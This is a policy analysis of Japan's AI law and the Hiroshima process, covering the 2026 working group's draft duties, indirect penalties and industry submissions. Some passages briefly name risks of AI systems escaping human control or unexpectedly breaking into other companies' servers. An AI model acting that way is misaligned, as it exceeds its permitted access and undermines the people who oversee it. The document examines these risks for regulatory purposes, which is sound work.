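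Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* reports another defence, from Taira, the digital minister at the time of the bill. Taira named four dangers that no country can handle alone: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that evolve by themselves and the loss of human control. Taira argued that tightening rules only in the West would create imbalance instead of safety, so international governance must include China. Japan contributes to that governance through the Hiroshima process.

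Taira's argument is reasonable against rules that hold back only a country's own developers. It is weaker against a duty on every company that offers a powerful model in Japan, because that duty would also cover Chinese companies. The Hiroshima process has not solved the problem so far either, since no Chinese developers are on the OECD's list.

### A gap between leadership abroad and duties at home

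The opposite judgment is that Japan asks the world's developers to meet standards that it does not require of anyone at home. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, published by the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, responds to a similar criticism. It describes Japan's leadership at Hiroshima alongside a domestic system of non-binding guidelines and a law without direct penalties. The think tank says people have sometimes misunderstood this system as "hands-off", and calls it a hybrid of soft and hard law.

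Calling Japan's approach a hybrid of hard and soft law is fair for many ordinary harms. Oh-Ebashi lists Japanese laws on personal data, copyright and consumer protection that already apply to AI, and companies that break them can face civil or criminal liability. But these laws do not require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders test it for weaknesses, or report misuse. On those points, which are central to the Hiroshima Code, Japan relies almost entirely on soft law.

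The think tank FPF answers the charge of a gap differently. It compares the Japanese, Korean and EU laws and finds that all three draw, explicitly or implicitly, on values developed at the OECD and in the Hiroshima process, such as transparency, fairness and safety, though they apply them in different ways. Clifford Chance noticed a similar overlap between the Article 13 guidelines and the EU's duties for providers of high-risk AI, for example on managing risks and informing users.

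This is true, but it is a weaker defense of the Act than it might seem. The G7 had already settled the "what" in October 2023, in more detail than the Act contains. A national law could mainly add the "how", and Japan added little of that for developers.

FPF acknowledges that Japan's enforcement may look weak compared with the EU's fines, but argues that the threat of "naming and shaming" could still deter companies that value their reputation. The Act provides a doubtful legal basis for that threat, and Clifford Chance notes that the December guidelines do not mention public naming.

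Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo give the fullest explanation of why voluntary rules might work in Japan, in a review for the journal *Risk Sciences*. They point to Japan's tradition of administrative guidance, in which agencies steer companies through recommendations. Companies pay close attention to compliance and reputation, and ministries work closely with organised business. Under these conditions, voluntary guidelines can constrain companies in practice. KeAi Publishing's October 2026 summary of the review, *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, concerns the Act and not the Hiroshima process.

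In March 2026 the health ministry sent the Article 13 guidelines to the Japan Hospital Association and asked it to pass them on to its members. The notice listed Cabinet Office officials as contacts. Through notices like this, thousands of organisations can learn what the government expects without inspections or fines. But hospitals mostly use AI built by others, and the Code is meant for the developers of the most advanced systems. Many of these developers are American companies with weaker ties to Japanese ministries and trade associations, so the conditions that Wang and Yokoyama describe are likely to be weakest for the companies most important to the Code's purpose.

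Wang and Yokoyama also judge the Act by its own main goal, to get more people to use AI. According to KeAi Publishing, personal use of generative AI has risen sharply since the Diet passed the law in May 2025, and trials within companies are near international levels. Small firms still lag behind large ones in putting AI to real use. In Wang and Yokoyama's surveys across countries, Japanese respondents scored among the highest on knowledge of AI but were the least confident that they understood it. Their reluctance had more to do with a lack of trust than with rejection of the technology. This gives some support to the government's view that a lack of trust holds back AI use in Japan. However, the rise in use since the law passed does not show that the Act caused it.

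On safety, they warn briefly that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare, high-impact events. They do not apply this to the G7 texts, but the dangers at the top of the Code's list, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, are events of this kind. A company's good record in ordinary years is poor evidence of what it will do when a disclosure could ruin it. Tonomura and colleagues made much the same argument about frontier models in their February 2024 draft.

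The best evidence on the other side is that about a quarter of the organisations that have reported to the OECD are Japanese, a large share for a country with few leading AI developers. Companies evidently do respond to encouragement. But the first reports appeared before the Diet passed the Act, so the Act can hardly have prompted them, and no one has checked them.

Wang and Yokoyama fear that a law devoted to promotion may make it harder to introduce regulation later, if it is needed. They see a partial remedy in the yearly revision of the AI Basic Plan, which lets the government change policy without amending the Act. The government can use the plan to shift money, staff and priorities, but it would need new legislation from the Diet to require developers to report incidents like the one at the hospitals and to punish those that don't.

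## The 2026 review and the proposal for binding duties

The government began preparing new legislation in October 2026, just over a year after the Act came fully into force. On 27 November it presented an outline of the bill (the 2026 amendment outline). Under the proposal, providers of the most capable AI would have to take safety measures and report serious incidents, and the state could give them orders and punish those that disobeyed. Less than two years earlier, the government's study group had recommended a law without penalties.

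### Why the government reopened the law

The first sign of change was a draft revision of the AI Basic Plan, which the government released in June 2026, about six months after the cabinet approved the original. The draft highlighted the growing risk of cyberattacks that exploit AI, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which relays a Jiji Press report. The proposed response was still cooperative. Japan would work more closely with foreign government agencies and AI developers, and support technology for detecting AI-generated content.

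Officials gave the public less than a week to comment on the draft AI Basic Plan. In *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見*, the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, objected that this was hardly enough time for the government to learn industry's views and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the Article 13 guidelines. Hurried consultation is riskier for a policy that relies on companies' goodwill than for one that relies on fines.

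On 14 July, the cabinet approved *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which keeps the four policy areas of the first plan. Its new themes, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026), include faster use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and avoiding dependence on particular vendors or countries. One Asia Lawyers Group noted that the plan also commits the government to "active and constant review" of the system, including the Act. The Act's review clause already allowed changes, but the plan made the review a stated policy.

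On 26 October the Cabinet Office told its panel of AI experts how a new working group would carry out this review. The news site 日本時事新聞 reported that the group would consider changing existing law because high-performance AI might seriously endanger people's lives if it were misused or behaved unexpectedly (*政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会*, 2026).

George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the seven-member group. The other members are two professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. The lawyers are Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, who helped write the February 2024 draft that included penalties.

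Prime Minister Takaichi publicly backed the review on 9 November, telling an international conference on AI security organised by the French government that Japan would go ahead with revising the Act and related systems. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports the remark as Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for AI strategy, described it to reporters the next day.

Takaichi remained keen on AI. On 1 October she had called the use of high-performance AI throughout society indispensable to Japan's growth. In late November another government council was discussing how to ease rules that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. The government was therefore considering looser rules for businesses that use AI while preparing duties for the few companies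 that provide the most powerful models.

### Article 16 in practice

The working group first met on 28 October. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that debating only whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. The minutes record the members' views without their names.

Much of the discussion concerned Article 16, which lets the state gather information and give guidance but not compel anyone to answer. Members found that this voluntary arrangement had worked in some places but not in others. One view was that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Members also asked whether the state could demand a report when harm was only likely, instead of waiting until someone's rights had been harmed. They noted that the laws for particular industries mostly govern the use of AI and leave the development and testing of models without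 rules.

Stronger evidence came three weeks later, on 18 November, when the working group circulated a draft of its conclusions. 日本時事新聞 summarised the draft in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). According to the draft, some businesses had not cooperated with inquiries the state made under Article 16. The draft does not identify the businesses or the inquiries.

The study group had wanted legal restrictions only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work, and this finding gave the government cases in which such effort had failed. The businesses had arguably also broken their duty to cooperate under Article 7.

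Still, one sentence in a draft is weak evidence. Without knowing how many companies refused or what officials had asked for, outsiders can't tell whether there was a general breakdown in cooperation or one or two firms were protecting trade secrets. It is also unclear whether the companies were Japanese. If they were foreign, their refusals would not contradict the study group's view that Japanese companies are careful about compliance, and would strengthen the case for a law that reaches foreign companies.

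### Which AI and which dangers

At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials proposed new law only for specified risks from AI systems above a certain level of performance. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other risks from those systems and all risks from less capable ones. Officials also gave priority to rules for businesses that provide AI as a service, because criminal law and industry laws already cover much of what users do.

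The draft of 18 November kept to this approach. The working group considered it inappropriate to regulate AI development or use as such, and saw no need to change Japan's basic policy of promotion. It limited the new rules to dangers that had become especially prominent since the Act passed:

- misuse of AI for cyberattacks
- misuse for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials
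- unexpected behaviour by AI that causes serious disruption to society

The G7's 2023 list for developers included most of these dangers. The third is close to the loss of human control, the only risk for which the 2025 study group found no relevant Japanese statute.

Two tests would decide which providers the law covers. First, the AI must be able to play a central part in causing serious harm. The working group would consider leaving out services whose design makes them low-risk, for example because they serve one specialised purpose. Second, the service must be used in Japan. A foreign company's service would "naturally" fall under the law if people in Japan used it to a certain extent. The working group reasoned that a domestic law should cover only services that could cause serious harm in Japan, and that providers need to be able to recognise that they have a legal duty.

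Many Japanese companies build their products on another company's model. In such cases, the working group thought it reasonable for the original provider to take the safety measures. It warned against automatically imposing the same duties on a company that only incorporates an AI system whose safety is already ensured under the law. This approach would leave most Japanese businesses outside the law's scope and place much of the burden on a few developers, many of them American. Jiji Press reported that the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind (*Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties*, 2026, carried by Tuoi Tre News).

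### What providers would have to do

The draft of 18 November has five parts, four of which officials had presented a week earlier. The working group then divided reporting into two kinds and added a larger role for AISI.

| | The Act since 2025 | Draft of 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Voluntary guidelines | A legal duty to take measures against the risks of AI |
| Reports | Officials can ask questions, without a penalty for refusing | A duty to report serious harm, and a state power to demand reports |
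| State intervention | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders on safety measures |
| Penalties | None | Penalties for breaching the reporting duty or an order |
| AISI | Tests models with the developer's consent | A larger role, not yet defined |

Press accounts of the outline presented on 27 November match this structure and add examples. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites a Kyodo News report that providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons. They would also have to prevent the AI from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers. People who only use AI would not face penalties.

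These duties overlap with the Hiroshima Code's provisions on misuse and incidents, but the accounts of the outline mention no duty to have outsiders test a model before release, publish the results or protect model weights. On this evidence, the bill would make part of the Code binding and leave the rest voluntary.

The draft also tries to limit the work for companies. The working group wants Japan's rules to fit with those of other countries, since global companies must follow several countries' rules at once. It also wants officials to take care with trade secrets and to avoid asking for reports that duplicate what other laws already require.

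### Indirect penalties

The working group rejected direct penalties for what companies do, or fail to do, when they develop or use AI. It preferred "indirect" penalties, which apply when a company does not respond to the state's demands.

Suppose a provider offers a powerful model with poor safeguards against helping hackers. With a direct penalty, the state could fine the provider for the poor safeguards. Under the 2026 amendment outline, the government would first recommend improvements, then issue an order if the provider ignored the recommendation. The provider would face a penalty only if it disobeyed the order. If it complied, it would escape punishment under this law, even if the poor safeguards had already caused harm.

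The draft of 18 November was not entirely clear about which breaches would be punished. Its explanation mentions companies that do not follow a recommendation, while its list of legal provisions mentions only breaches of the reporting duty or of an order. Jiji and Kyodo both describe penalties for disobeying orders, so the government has probably decided that it must issue an order before it can punish a company over its safeguards. But the wording of the list suggests that a provider that breached the reporting duty by concealing serious harm could face a penalty without first receiving an order.

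The study group had noted in 2025 that legislators must define exactly what they punish. Indirect penalties solve this problem, because "adequate safeguards" is a vague standard for a fine, but an order can specify exactly what a company must do. Indirect penalties also protect providers from punishment for a danger that nobody had foreseen.

The drawback is that recommendations and orders take time, and an attack may be over before officials issue either. A company faces no penalty for its first failure under this law, which weakens its incentive to invest in safety before release. At the October meeting, members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties when public safety was at risk. The November draft excluded direct penalties, and the accounts of it do not mention emergency orders.

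In the earlier example of criminals who used a model to attack hospitals, a provider covered by the law would have to report the incident and answer officials' questions. It could face a penalty for refusing to do so or for disobeying an order to fix the model, but not for releasing the model with the weakness.

### What companies told the working group

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The Cabinet Office published the submissions from four and withheld those from Sakana AI and OpenAI.

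Anthropic went furthest in support of binding rules. It called developers' voluntary efforts insufficient and favoured clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It said binding duties should include reporting serious incidents and publishing or submitting a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to be accepted in several countries, and proposed counting a company's report under the Hiroshima process towards its reporting duties under Japanese law.

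The Diet committees had asked for something similar in 2025. Anthropic's proposal would reduce duplication and give companies a reason to take part in the OECD's reporting framework, which offers them little beyond publicity. But a Hiroshima report describes a company's general practices, so it could not replace a report on a particular incident or the confidential details that officials might demand afterwards. The working group's draft contains only those two kinds of reporting, so the proposal would matter more if the government added regular risk reports.

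Google was more cautious and advised against a rigid approach. It asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a company makes its AI available. It said that if Japan required incident reports, they should fit with existing reports on cyber incidents and be limited to, for example, cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. Google also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, whatever its size or home country and whether or not it publishes its model's weights.

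The outline partly meets Google's wishes, since the reported versions do not require a company to obtain approval before release. In practice, though, a provider would do much of the work of making a model refuse dangerous requests before releasing it. The working group also wants the government to be able to collect information quickly once serious harm is likely. Google's objection is in tension with the Hiroshima Code, which lists testing before release as its first action.

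SB Intuitions, an AI developer in the SoftBank group, worried that if the rules did not reach services from foreign companies or servers abroad, the burden would fall unfairly on firms that took precautions in Japan. It therefore asked for a system that works the same way wherever a provider is based. It also wanted officials to demand only the information they need and to protect trade secrets.

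The draft that followed a week later covers foreign services and protects trade secrets, as SB Intuitions had asked. The companies did not necessarily shape it, since working group members had already warned in October that rules Japan could not enforce abroad would mainly burden domestic firms.

Extending the law to foreign companies is easier than enforcing it against them. A foreign provider may have no reason to obey an order if it has neither an office nor paying customers in Japan. Enforcement is harder still for models whose weights anyone can download, because people can run them without any service from the developer. Members raised the case of such models with unknown developers in October. The November draft, which places its duties on providers of AI services, has no obvious solution for it.

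### What remains undecided

The most important gap is the capability threshold. Officials gave the working group two foreign examples, both based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" from 10²⁵ operations upwards, while California and some other American states set the threshold at 10²⁶. One member expected the amount of computation needed to fall and wanted categories based on measured ability as well. Such categories would cover small but dangerous models that a computation threshold would miss, but someone would have to run the tests. AISI would be the natural choice because it already evaluates models.

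The size of the penalties is also open, as the draft of 18 November gave neither the type of penalty nor a maximum. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports a maximum fine, a prison term, on-site inspections and public naming of companies that do not comply. These details are unconfirmed, as they do not appear in Jiji's report or in the secondhand account of Kyodo's report. For comparison, the working group's papers listed maximum fines of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and $1 million under the American state laws.

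The government also has to decide how many users in Japan a service would need to fall under the law and what AISI's larger role would involve. Kyodo reported on 11 November that the government planned to publish a complete reform plan by the end of the year, according to IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026). After the outline appeared, Jiji reported that the government wanted to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet, but gave no date.
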